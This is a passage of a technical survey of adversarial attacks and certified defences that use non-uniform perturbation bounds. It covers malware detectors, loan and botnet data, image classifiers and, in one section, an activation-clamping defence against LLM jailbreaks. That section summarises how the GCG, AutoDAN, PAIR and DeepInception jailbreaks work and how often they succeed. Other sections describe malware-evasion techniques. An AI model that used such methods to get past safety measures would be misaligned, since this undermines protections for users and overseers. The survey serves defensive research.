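The Windows experiment used EMBER, a public set of 2,381 features extracted from Windows programs. The test attacks added bytes to real malware, which changed only three groups of features. A mask that allowed changes in just those groups raised detection to 95.8%, by far the best result on this data. Knowing which features an attacker can change therefore helped more than any estimate from correlations. However, the mask was based on knowledge of the same attacks used in the test, so it might do worse against attacks on other features.

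More surprisingly, non-uniform training also helped against uniform attacks. When training perturbations averaged 1 in size, the spam detector resisted 40.2% of one-step attacks at ε = 0.5 after uniform training and 81.3% after Mahalanobis training. Part of the reason may be that some non-uniform perturbations are larger than the uniform limit allows, even when the average sizes are equal, so Erdemir and colleagues also trained a model under both limits at once. In one test with stronger attacks, the model trained under the uniform limit resisted 30.5% of attacks, the one under both limits 47.9%, and the one under the Mahalanobis limit alone 61.8%. Perturbations that satisfy both limits are never larger than the uniform limit allows, so the direction of the training perturbations must matter as well as their size.

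They also computed certificates for 1,000 spammers. The method replaces each unit of the network with a looser linear description. It then finds the smallest lead the correct label can have anywhere within the limit, and gives a certificate if that lead is positive.

| Limit covered by the certificate | Uniform training | Mahalanobis training |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 34.7% | 43.0% |
| Shapley | 72.6% | 74.7% |
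| Correlation with the label | 76.8% | 78.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 80.2% | 81.3% |

Within each row, both models face the same perturbations, and Mahalanobis training did better every time. The higher figures in the lower rows don't establish Erdemir and colleagues' further conclusion that non-uniform limits give tighter certificates, because the rows cover different sets of perturbations and a smaller set is easier to certify. With the correlation and Shapley weights as the paper defines them, and the same ε of 0.3, the non-uniform sets would contain the uniform one and should be harder to certify, so the experiments presumably scaled them differently.

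Randomized smoothing gives a second kind of certificate. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the most common label. With equal noise on all features, the method certified 51.0% of samples for the uniformly trained model and 61.8% for the other. With noise shaped by the covariances of legitimate accounts, it certified 66.5% and 90.1%.

### When an attacker can only add

Malware authors often face limits that depend on direction. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors that count how often each of about 100 keywords occurs in a PDF file. Removing an embedded object and its keyword can corrupt the file, but appending new objects is easy, so they allowed no count to fall. They also capped each count at 100 and added at most 50 keywords in total. The change to a count x_i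 therefore has bounds ℓ_i = 0 and u_i = 100 − x_i, and the limit on added keywords is an ℓ1 budget.

Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear detector. The attack raises one keyword's count to its upper bound before changing the next, like the steepest step under an ℓ1 budget on images. The first keyword was usually /Linearized, which occurs mainly in legitimate files. Attackers who had only a surrogate trained on 100 files did nearly as well.

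Neural networks seemed much more robust because their scores were nearly flat around most malicious files, so the gradient could not guide the attack. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards known benign ones, the attack evaded the networks more often, which shows that one-way bounds had not protected these detectors.

Setting the lower bound to zero also assumes that the attacker's tools can only add objects. EvadeML, the attack that Erdemir and colleagues used in their PDF test, can also remove and swap them.

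### Scores that never fall

Upper bounds do little to restrain an attacker who can add almost unlimited content to a file. A detector can still resist every addition if its malware score f is monotonic, meaning that it never falls when a feature rises. For a linear score, this means having no negative weights. When ℓ_i = 0 for every feature, any allowed change turns x into some x′ with x′_i ≥ x_i, so f(x′) ≥ f(x) whatever the upper bounds are. If the original file was above the alarm threshold, the altered one is too. This guarantee applies only to malware disguised as benign, since additions can still make a benign program look malicious.

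In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) prove this for any set of program transformations that can't lower a feature's value. They also prove a converse, that every detector that resists all the allowed transformations is equivalent to a monotone detector on suitable new features. The converse is of limited use because a single new feature equal to the detector's own verdict satisfies it, and the theorem gives no way to find good features without already having a robust detector.

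Monotonicity reduces accuracy because no feature can count as evidence that a program is benign. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports that networks without negative weights are more robust and recommends them for malware detection. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) starts from such a network and loosens the restriction to regain accuracy.

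Gimenez and colleagues measured how much monotonicity worsens detection, using 40 hand-picked features that are hard to reduce in a Windows program, such as the number of sections. Their measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random malicious program gets a higher score than a random benign one. Making the models monotone lowered it from 89.9% to 69.0% for a neural network and from 92.3% to 76.2% for boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees. No attack evaded the monotone models, but none evaded the ordinary network either, and attacks on the ordinary boosted trees failed for 99% of the programs. With these features, the benefit of monotonicity is therefore a guarantee against untried attacks.

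EMBER's features don't provide such a guarantee. Monotone boosted trees resisted attacks on only 73.5% of programs, compared with 75.0% for ordinary boosted trees. Some EMBER features describe proportions, which can fall even when an attacker only adds content. If 100 of a file's 1,000 bytes are zeros, adding 1,000 nonzero bytes cuts the share of zeros from 10% to 5%. A one-way bound on changes to the file therefore doesn't always give a one-way bound on changes to its features.

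### Reducing the cost of a monotone detector

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, November 2026) introduced MalSets, an Android malware detector that needs non-negative weights only in its last step. Its input is the set of text strings extracted from an app, such as permissions and function calls. A general text encoder converts each string to a list of numbers, and a small network converts that list to 200 scores. For each of these scores, MalSets keeps the highest value among the app's strings. It then adds up these maxima with non-negative weights.

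An example with two positions instead of 200 shows why adding strings can't help the attacker. Suppose an app has two strings with scores (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3). The maximum scores at each position are (0.9, 0.3). Adding a benign string with scores (0.1, 0.5) changes them to (0.9, 0.5). If the last step had weights of 1 and −1, the total would fall from 0.6 to 0.4, so MalSets allows no negative weights in that step. The network that scores the strings can have weights of any sign because it processes each string separately.

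Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month, and tested them from July 2022 to December 2024. Attackers could insert up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps. The table gives F1, which combines the share of malware detected and the share of alarms that are correct. No attack evaded any of the monotone detectors, while the strongest white-box attack evaded each of the other detectors at least 96% of the time.

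| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Neural network on a fixed list of features | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

MalSets loses the least, partly because it reads every string in an app. If a benign app contains all the features of a malicious app, a monotone detector must score the benign app at least as high. This affects 32% of malicious apps with the fixed list of 10,000 features that the other detectors use, but only 3% with all strings.

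Whether the remaining loss in F1 is acceptable depends on how often attackers modify their apps. In a further experiment, Herzog and colleagues modified every malicious app and included the modified apps in the monthly updates. The F1 of the ordinary version of MalSets fell from 48.1 to 36.7 when modification stoped as soon as an app passed as benign, and to 30.3 when it continued further. The monotone version stayed at 38.4, which is 9.7 points below the ordinary version when no apps are modified and 1.7 to 8.1 points above it when all malicious apps are. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who remove or disguise features, whom Herzog and colleagues exclude.

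### When features depend on each other

Some changes lower one feature and raise another. A malware author can replace a call to the Windows function CreateFile with a call to the similar CreateFileEx, which lowers the count for the first function by 1 and raises the count for the second by 1, leaving their sum unchanged. A box that covers this change must let each count move separately, so it also allows one to fall without the other rising.

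Gimenez and colleagues use this in ERDALT, a network whose first layer learns weighted sums that known attacks don't lower, followed by a monotone network. On EMBER it resisted attacks on 96.0% of programs, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network, and its area under the ROC curve was slightly higher (93.0% against 91.6%). In practice its robustness isn't certified, because it learns from 1,033 example attacks and can't account for transformations missing from them.

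Loan data contain stricter relations. The monthly instalment I depends on the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1).

A $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332.14. At the same rate and duration, a $9,000 loan has an instalment of $298.93. A box that lets the amount range from $9,000 to $11,000 and the instalment from $298.93 to $365.36 contains both loans, but it also contains a $9,000 loan with an instalment of $332.14, which is too high for that rate and duration. With rate and duration fixed, the valid combinations form a line through the box, so an attack that changes the two features independently will almost always produce an invalid combination.

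Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) tested attacks under rules like this one in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*. Their loan data had 94 simple bounds, 19 features that can't change and 10 relations between features, seven of them non-linear. Their data on traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers) had 324 unchangeable features and 360 relations. They criticise Erdemir and colleagues' perturbation limits because changes within those limits can still break relations between features.

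Their method turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the input satisfies the rule. For a = b the penalty is |a − b|, and for a ≤ b it is max(0, a − b). If an input must satisfy several rules, the penalties add up, and if one of several is enough, the smallest penalty counts. Two attacks use these penalties:

- C-PGD is projected gradient descent on the loss minus the penalties. It repairs relations that the gradient can't handle after each step.
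- MoEvA2 is a genetic algorithm. It starts from copies of the original input, combines and randomly changes them, and keeps those that do best on three aims: fooling the model, staying close to the original and satisfying the rules. It needs the model's output score but no gradients.

The table shows the results on neural networks. "Valid" is the percentage of inputs for which the attack found a version that satisfied the rules and the distance limit. "Fooled" is the percentage misclassified regardless of the rules, and "both" is the real success rate.

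| Attack | Loans: valid | Loans: fooled | Loans: both | Botnet: valid | Botnet: fooled | Botnet: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 0 | 22.2 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| PGD, then repaired | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C-PGD | 61.7 | 22.0 | 9.9 | 0 | 17.6 | 0 |
| MoEvA2 | 100 | 99.9 | 97.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On the botnet data, an evaluator who used ordinary PGD without checking the rules would report a 100% success rate, but only with inputs that can't exist. Discarding those inputs would lower the rate to 0%, and the evaluator could then call the model safe, even though MoEvA2 fooled it every time.

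The repaired version of PGD passes each finished perturbation to a solver, which searches for a nearby valid input. On the botnet data, the repair always produced valid inputs, but none of them still fooled the model. Similarly, post-hoc clipping often ruined perturbations optimized without the cap. C-PGD applies the rules during the search but also failed on the botnet data. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to the gradients of the dataset's 360 relations, which can point in conflicting directions.

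They also tested two defences. Retraining the models on successful MoEvA2 inputs cut the attack's success from 100% to 0.8% on the botnet network, but only from 97.5% to 85.2% on the loan network. The other defence adds features that each record whether exactly one of two existing features is at or above its average. The attacker must keep these features consistent with the originals. This defence lowered MoEvA2's success to 0% on the botnet network and 80.4% on the loan network.

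These extra rules exclude no real loan or network connection, because the new features are computed from the old ones. An attacker who changes only the original features and then recalculates the new ones will satisfy every extra rule. Part of the improvement may therefore come from making the attack's search harder, and the defence needs testing against an attack that recalculates the new features.

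### Adjusting the penalty for each rule

C-PGD gives every penalty the same fixed weight. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, let the weights adapt. Their attack looks for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that makes the model err while satisfying g_j(x + δ) ≤ b_j for every rule j. To ½‖δ‖² it adds two terms per rule,

λ_j ζ_j + ½ρ_j ζ_j²,

where ζ_j is the amount by which the input breaks the rule. (If the input satisfies the rule, ζ_j is zero or negative, but never below −λ_j/ρ_j.) The requirement that the model err gets the same two terms. This construction is called an augmented Lagrangian. The attack alternates between a gradient step on δ and an update that adds ρ_j ζ_j to the multiplier λ_j. From time to time, it can also increase ρ_j for rules that the input still breaks.

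The multiplier λ makes exact solutions possible without an enormous penalty weight ρ. For example, if an attack must minimise ½δ² subject to δ ≥ 1, the solution is δ = 1. With ρ = 1 and no multiplier, the minimum of ½δ² + ½(1 − δ)² is at δ = 0.5, which is 0.5 short of the constraint. A larger ρ moves the minimum closer to 1 but never reaches it. With the multiplier, the first round also gives 0.5, but λ then rises to 0.5. The next two rounds give 0.75 and 0.875, and each further round halves the remaining gap while ρ stays at 1.

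The table compares the attack, CAPx, with PGD and MoEvA2 under an ℓ2 limit of 0.4. It gives the percentage of inputs on which each attack fooled the model and satisfied the rules. The short runs had 300 iterations and the long ones 625. MoEvA2 also kept ten times as many candidates in its long runs as in its short ones.

| Data | PGD, short | MoEvA2, short | CAPx, short | MoEvA2, long | CAPx, long |
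|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.0 | 19.4 | 45.2 | 69.4 | 56.6 |
| Network traffic | 2.2 | 63.4 | 83.8 | 95.6 | 94.4 |
| Medical devices | 12.6 | 95.2 | 97.8 | 97.0 | 97.4 |
| Water treatment | 32.8 | 89.0 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| Water distribution | 1.0 | 3.8 | 25.6 | 28.0 | 28.8 |

CAPx did better in every short run, but with a larger search MoEvA2 did clearly better on loans and slightly better on network traffic. The larger search was slow. On loans, each iteration of MoEvA2 took about 2 seconds, compared with a third of a second for CAPx, and on the other data it took at least 70 times as long as CAPx.

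Nishad and colleagues also looked for a single perturbation that works on many inputs, which is much harder when every input has to satisfy the rules. They computed it from 400 correctly classified normal samples and added it to 3,000 new ones, so a success means causing a false alarm rather than hiding an attack. It succeeded on 75.4% of the medical device samples and 58.3% of the network traffic, but only 2.9% of the loans. The best earlier method reached 35.1%, 10.3% and 0%.

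The results for the two water plants depend on a weaker test of validity. These data came without rules for valid inputs, so Nishad and colleagues looked for a weighted sum of the sensor and actuator readings that stays near zero during normal operation. An altered input counts as valid if this sum is at most one standard deviation above its normal average. The test has no lower limit, so a large negative sum also passes, and a single sum can't represent all the physical relations in a plant. Ordinary PGD, which ignores the test, still succeeded on 32.8% of the water treatment samples. Some of the perturbations counted as successes may therefore be physically impossible.

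## Bounds learned from recorded perturbations or computed from the model

The bounds for malware and credit data came from feature statistics or from knowledge of what an attacker can change. A developer who has neither can record attacks and take the bounds from them. The simplest learned box sets ℓ_i to the minimum recorded change in element i and u_i to the maximum. If three recorded attacks changed a pixel by −0.02, 0.01 and 0.05, its interval runs from −0.02 to 0.05.

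### How much a recorded box covers

Suppose the developer has N independent recordings and a new attack of the same kind arrives. In any one element, the new change is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 values. It falls outside the interval only if it is the smallest or the largest, so it lies inside with probability (N − 1)/(N + 1). With 999 recordings this is 99.8%. If the d elements vary independently and continuously, the whole perturbation lies inside the box with probability

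((N − 1)/(N + 1))^d.

This is about 82% for 100 elements, but only 0.2% for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Reaching 95% for such an image would take about 120,000 recordings.

Real perturbations often break these assumptions in ways that raise the coverage. If all elements rise and fall together, coverage can be as high as 99.8% for any number of elements. Ties also raise coverage. An attack that takes signed steps under a cap of 8/255 leaves many values at exactly −8/255 or 8/255. If each value is equally likely to end at either extreme, there is a more than 99% chance that 20 recordings will include both extremes at all 3,072 positions, in which case the learned box is the same as the recorded attacker's cap.

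The 0.2% figure also understates how useful the box is, because a perturbation counts as outside even if only one value is slightly outside its interval. With 999 recordings, a new attack leaves its interval at about six of the 3,072 values on average. For a linear score with an average absolute weight of 0.01, cutting six changes by 0.01 each reduces the attack's effect on the score by about 0.0006, while changing every value by 8/255 with the best sign shifts the score by 0.96. Leaving the interval matters more when an attack relies on a few large changes or, like FMN-L1, only just crosses the decision boundary.

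When the bounds are the smallest and largest recordings, one faulty recording can also make an interval far too wide. Quantile bounds avoid this by discarding a fixed share of the recordings at each end. Cutting at the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles keeps about 99% of the changes in each element, but the chance that a whole perturbation fits in the box drops to 37% for 100 independent elements and almost to zero for 3,072. A developer can compensate by widening every interval by the same factor, chosen using attacks that were not used to fit the box. If the developer picks the smallest factor that makes the box contain all of 99 such attacks, the box will contain a new attack of the same kind with a probability of 99%, regardless of the number of elements.

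None of these probabilities holds for an attacker who adapts. Someone who knows the box can choose a change outside it or a new combination inside it. If one recorded attack changed two pixels by (0.1, 0) and another by (0, 0.1), the box also contains (0.1, 0.1), which raises a linear score with equal positive weights twice as much as either recorded change. Retraining the model can also change the attacks, because the same attack method will then follow different gradients.

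No published study appears to have fitted such a box to recorded attacks and compared success inside and outside it. The closest work either learns from recorded changes that are not attacks or sets bounds on values inside the network.

### A set learned from pairs of images

A cap treats all directions and all inputs alike, which *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts as a fundamental limitation. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, avoid this by learning from pairs of inputs, such as a photograph and the same photograph with artificial fog. Their model is a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks:

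- The encoder sees both images and describes the change between them as a list of numbers, called the code.
- The prior network sees only the clean image and predicts which codes to expect.
- The decoder takes the clean image and a code and produces a changed image.

Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the changed image and penalises the encoder for straying from the prior network's prediction. The perturbation set for an image x is then

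S(x) = {g(μ(x) + σ(x) · u, x) : ‖u‖₂ ≤ r},

where g is the decoder, μ(x) and σ(x) are the predicted mean and spread of each number in the code, and u is the code measured relative to them. The radius r is the length of the longest u among pairs held back from training. Because r is a single number, coverage doesn't shrink as the number of pixels grows. With 1,000 images held back, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, the chance that a new image of the same kind needs a longer code is about 1 in 1,000.

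The learned set can require pixels to change together, which a box cannot do. Suppose every recorded change brightens or darkens two neighbouring pixels equally, by up to 0.3. The smallest box around these changes also allows (0.3, −0.3), which brightens one pixel and darkens the other. A decoder that turns a one-number code t into the change (t, t) produces only equal changes. The decoder also takes the image as input, so the same code can change two images differently.

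Wong and Kolter propose two criteria for a good set. The "necessary subset" property requires the set to contain a close approximation of each changed image in the recorded data. The "sufficient likelihood" property requires the recorded changes to be probable when the model draws codes at random. They prove that training the autoencoder well enough limits the error on both. The set can still contain changes that never occur in reality, because a decoder that is accurate on average can produce extreme images for a few codes.

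The average squared error of the best approximation was 0.005 for corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is a typical error of about 0.07 per value, more than twice the common cap of 8/255. The learned set therefore only approximates the recorded images, whereas a box made from the smallest and largest recorded changes contains every recorded change.

They also tested the method on handwritten digits with known perturbation sets. For random rotations, shifts and changes of size, the error was 0.11, and one changed version of each digit was enough to reach that error. For noise capped at 0.3, the error was 0.25 to 0.27. The method did worse when the true set was a plain box, probably because independent noise in every pixel has no shared pattern for a code to describe.

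### Training on the learned set

For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter applied 12 corruptions at their highest severity, including blur, snow, fog and heavy JPEG compression, to produce 600,000 changed training images. They then ran projected gradient descent on the code instead of the pixels to train and test classifiers. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last three columns show robust accuracy at radii that cover a quarter, half and three quarters of the recorded codes.

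| Training | Clean | Recorded corruptions | Three unseen corruptions | r = 2.7 | r = 3.9 | r = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| On the recorded corruptions | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| On random samples from the set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| On attacks within the set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 55.6 |
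| On attacks under a pixel cap | 89.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 60.2 | 50.7 | 23.6 |

Training on attacks within the set gave the highest robust accuracy at all three radii, as expected, since the training and test attacks used the same decoder. The results on real corruptions are better evidence that the set is useful. Training on these attacks gave higher accuracy than training directly on the recorded images, by 2.6 points on the recorded corruptions and by 4.9 points on unseen corruptions from the same three families. Direct training gave less protection against attacks on the code than training under a pixel cap did, so training on every recorded corruption does not protect a model against the worst mixture of them.

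The radius also determines which corruptions the set includes. At a radius of 5, it contains all the motion blur, defocus blur and JPEG compression but leaves out fog, frost and snow. Wong and Kolter applied randomized smoothing to the code and certified up to 39.4% of test images at a radius of 3.9 and none at 10.2. These certificates cover the decoder's approximations of the corruptions, not the corrupted images.

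A second experiment used photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 kinds of lighting. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. Training on attacks within the learned set gave 35.4% robust accuracy at the full radius, compared with 27.1% for training on the recorded photographs. But training on the recorded photographs gave higher accuracy on the real test photographs, 45.2% against 41.7%. At the full radius, the attacks also began to cast dark shadows over objects, so some errors there may occur because the material is hard for anyone to see.

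### Limits on each neuron's change

Xu, Tao and Zhang (2022), in *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features*, come closer to learning bounds from recorded attacks, but they limit activations, the intermediate values a network's neurons compute, rather than pixels. They reason that small changes in activations preserve the shapes and patterns people see, even where individual pixels change a lot.

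The same numerical limit for every neuron worked poorly because neurons differ in scale, and because a given change means more near a neuron's usual values than far from them. Xu and colleagues therefore limit the change in rank. They record each neuron's activations on the training images and find the share F_i(a) of them that lie below the current value a. An attack may change this share by at most ε, so the activation must stay between

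F_i⁻¹(max(F_i(a) − ε, 0)) and F_i⁻¹(min(F_i(a) + ε, 1)).

Suppose a neuron's activations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ε is 0.1. An activation of 0 may move by 0.25 in either direction. An activation of 1 may fall by 0.35 or rise by 0.57, because values are sparser further from the mean. The box therefore has different lower and upper bounds for each neuron and image.

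Xu and colleagues used recorded attacks to set the size of ε. They ran the basic iterative method with a pixel cap of 4% of the range and measured the largest change in rank among the neurons of a layer, averaged over the attacked images. They then allowed their own attack 10% to 50% of that change. The recorded attacks thus provide one number per layer, and ordinary training images determine how it translates into bounds for each neuron.

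The attacker controls pixels and can't clip the activations directly, so the attack adds a penalty that grows steeply as a neuron approaches its bound. The penalty doesn't strictly enforce the bounds, but the largest changes averaged almost exactly the intended limits. Every path through the network must cross the bounded neurons, or the perturbation can bypass them. Activations must also be measured before any step that sets negative values to zero, because that step hides changes among those values.

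The table shows results on an adversarially trained ImageNet network. An attack counted as successful if the correct label was no longer among the model's top five. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Success | ℓ2 norm of the pixel change | Largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 58% | 14.49 | 0.04 |
| Activation bound, 10% | 61% | 6.65 | 0.11 |
| Activation bound, 20% | 86% | 15.43 | 0.24 |
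| Activation bound, 30% | 86% | 16.68 | 0.19 |
| Activation bound, 40% | 97% | 21.84 | 0.22 |
| Activation bound, 50% | 98% | 27.08 | 0.26 |

Loosening the activation bound raised the attack's success rate from 61% to 98%. Even at the tightest setting, the attack changed some pixels by much more than the basic iterative method allows, so training against small pixel changes offered little protection.

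Xu and colleagues tested whether people noticed the changes by showing them pairs of original and altered images for five seconds and asking which looked unreal. At the 40% setting, participants took the altered image for the real one in 36% of pairs; 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. A pixel-capped attack that was about as hard to notice succeeded on only 37% of images, compared with 97% for Xu and colleagues' attack. People could therefore sometimes spot the changes, but less easily than those of pixel attacks with similar success.

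### Holding a language model's activations in place

A defender can bound activations more directly than an attacker can, because the defender can change the network's calculations. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024) do this in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* to stop jailbreaks, prompts that trick a language model into answering harmful requests. They compared the activations that more than 30,000 prompts produced in Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. Plainly harmful prompts, which the model usually refuses, clustered in one region. Successful jailbreaks mostly lay outside it, especially in the early and middle layers.

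Their method, Activation Boundary Defense, replaces an activation value x in a chosen layer with

x′ = μ + α · tanh(β(x − μ)),

where μ is the layer's average value, measured on 400 harmful requests. The result always lies between μ − α and μ + α, so the defence puts the activations in a box. With α = 2 and β = 0.5, a value 0.2 above the average stays almost unchanged, while one 5 above it moves to 1.97 above it. Values near the average stay put only if α times β is close to 1.

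An automatic search chose α, β, the layers and the share of values to limit in each. It weighted blocking attacks at 0.8 and leaving layers unmodified at 0.2, and it selected two or three layers per model. The search used a version of the GCG attack, which optimises a string of text to append to the request. The table shows the percentage of 50 harmful requests for which the model gave no harmful answer. AutoDAN also optimises the prompt, PAIR has another language model rewrite it, and DeepInception uses a fixed template.

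| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-7B, bounded | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GCG | 4 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| AutoDAN | 6 | 44 | 98 | 100 |
| PAIR | 30 | 76 | 72 | 92 |
| DeepInception | 10 | 58 | 74 | 100 |

The paper's abstract reports an average of over 98%, but the average over the four attacks on Vicuna-7B is 69.5%. The defence stopped every GCG attack on that model but did much worse against the other three attacks, perhaps because its settings came from a search that used GCG. Gao and colleagues instead attribute the weaker results to Vicuna's weak safety training, which gives it a less clear boundary. Llama-2, which had more safety training, did better against those three attacks, though it also resisted them better without the defence.

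With the defence, all the measured jailbreak activations fell within the region of harmful prompts, compared with under 40% without it. Vicuna still answered 56% of AutoDAN's requests, so moving activations back into this region does not guarantee a refusal.

The defence has little effect on ordinary use. On 1,000 general instructions, Vicuna's average quality score was 3.33 out of 5 with the defence and 3.28 without it, and response times barely changed. A rival defence that first asks the model to analyse the user's intention stopped every attack in the table, but it lowered the quality score to 2.69 and nearly doubled the response time. None of the four attacks is designed to keep activations inside the box, and Gao and colleagues expect their defence to prompt new attacks.

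### The largest unequal box with a certificate

All these bounds describe recorded changes or activations. A developer can also use the model and an input to compute the largest box in which the model's answer provably stays the same. That proof also covers any learned box that fits inside the computed one.

Earlier certificates mostly used the same cap for every pixel, so the most sensitive pixels limited the cap for all the others. In *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019) give each pixel its own bound ε_i, equal in both directions. They look for the certified box with the largest volume by maximising the product of the ε_i.

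For a linear score, the largest box that cannot flip the label can be computed exactly. Suppose the weights are (2, −1, 0.5), as before, the pixel range is ignored, and the label flips if the score rises by more than 0.21. A perturbation with bounds ε_i can raise the score by at most 2ε₁ + ε₂ + 0.5ε₃. If the bounds are equal, each can be at most 0.06. The box with the largest volume gives each element a third of the permitted rise, so its bounds are 0.035, 0.07 and 0.14. Their geometric mean, which is the bound for a cube of the same volume, is 0.07 rather than 0.06. The gain is larger when the weights are more unequal, and an element with zero weight can change without limit.

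Liu and colleagues use two methods to estimate how far the values in each layer of a neural network can move. The first applies the corner rule to each neuron in turn. It can overestimate the range because it treats neurons as independent. For example, if two neurons both equal x and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but when x can vary by ε either way, the method gives a range of −2ε to 2ε. The second method encloses each non-linear step between two parallel lines, which lets it track how neurons depend on each other. Neither method always gives tighter bounds, so they use the better bound for each neuron.

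They then adjust all the ε_i by taking gradient steps on an augmented Lagrangian, the construction also used in CAPx. If the result narrowly fails the certificate, they shrink the whole box by 1% at a time until it passes. The certificate is valid, but the true largest box may be bigger than the one they find.

The table shows the average bounds for fully connected networks, converted to steps of 1/255 on the usual pixel scale. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothes.

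| Data | Training | Equal bounds | Unequal bounds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 3.8 | 4.4 | 1.18 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 8.8 | 21.4 | 2.42 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 2.7 | 3.9 | 1.47 |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.27 |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 0.7 | 3.6 | 5.20 |

On all three datasets, unequal bounds helped adversarially trained networks more than ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues infer that many pixels barely affect the output of adversarially trained networks, so those pixels can have wide bounds, like the elements with small weights in the linear example. On SVHN, the ordinary network's bounds average less than one step even when they are unequal. Since stored images can change only in whole steps, such a certificate covers little beyond the original image.

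The unequal box has a larger volume but is narrower than the equal box at the most sensitive pixels, so neither box contains the other. Both certificates are valid, and a developer can use them together.

### Different room in each direction

*Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2021) presents Amoeba, a method that also allows a different bound in each direction. In the paper's example, a model gives one label to inputs up to 0.5 and another to inputs above it. For an input of 0.3, a symmetric interval that keeps the label can extend only from 0.1 to 0.5, while an asymmetric one can start at 0 because decreasing the input doesn't change the label.

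Amoeba maximises the product of the intervals' total widths. On an ordinary Fashion-MNIST network, the average width was 1.41 times that of the equal box and 1.33 times that of the unequal symmetric box. Li and colleagues point out that the volume is therefore 1.33^784 times larger than that of the unequal symmetric box. This ratio has 98 digits, mostly because each picture has 784 pixels.

Volume can also reward room in directions that no attacker would use. In the linear example, with pixels at (0.95, 0.5, 0.02), the largest asymmetric box within the pixel range has these bounds on the changes:

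| Element | Weight | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.95 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.02 | 0.42 |

The first two elements can move only in the harmless direction, and the third uses up the whole permitted rise of 0.21. The certificate doesn't cover any increase in the first element, although an increase of 0.05 on its own would be safe. The smaller symmetric box is better for a developer who is concerned about such increases.

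Two groups disagree about whether one box shape would suit all inputs, which would let attackers reuse the same relative bounds for new images. Liu and colleagues compared boxes for different digits and found an average cosine similarity of 0.98 for an ordinary network and over 0.99 for an adversarially trained one, where 1 means identical proportions. Li and colleagues object that cosine similarity depends mainly on the widest bounds, while the images differ in where the narrow ones lie. They instead used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much width must move, and how far, to turn one box into the other. By this measure, the boxes for an adversarially trained convolutional network differed more than digits of different classes do. Adversarial training did make the shapes more alike for fully connected MNIST networks, so the answer seems to depend on the type of network.

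Li and colleagues also used the boxes to guide attacks, restricting the changes to pixels with the narrowest certified intervals. The table shows the results for Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack on a convolutional MNIST network, with pixel values from −1 to 1. All three versions of the attack succeeded on every image.

| Version of the attack | Pixels changed | ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
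| Original | 415 | 28.8 | 2.22 | 0.58 |
| Guided by symmetric boxes | 73 | 22.7 | 2.79 | 0.87 |
| Guided by Amoeba | 57 | 19.5 | 3.04 | 1.11 |

They call the guided attacks stronger because the ℓ1 norm is lower. But Amoeba's guidance raised the ℓ2 norm, which the original attack minimises, by 37% and nearly doubled the largest change. The perturbations are therefore more concentrated, which is better only if the aim is to reduce the total change or the number of changed pixels.

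Guidance did make projected gradient descent more effective under an ℓ2 budget of 5. It lowered the same network's accuracy from 20.8% to 15.4% and the ℓ1 norm of the perturbations from 86.5 to about 46. The original search, which could change any pixel, must therefore have missed successful perturbations within its budget. Under a cap of 0.2 per pixel, where leaving one pixel unchanged doesn't allow larger changes to others, accuracy stayed at 38.75% with guidance.

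## Defences trained for one bound and tested beyond it

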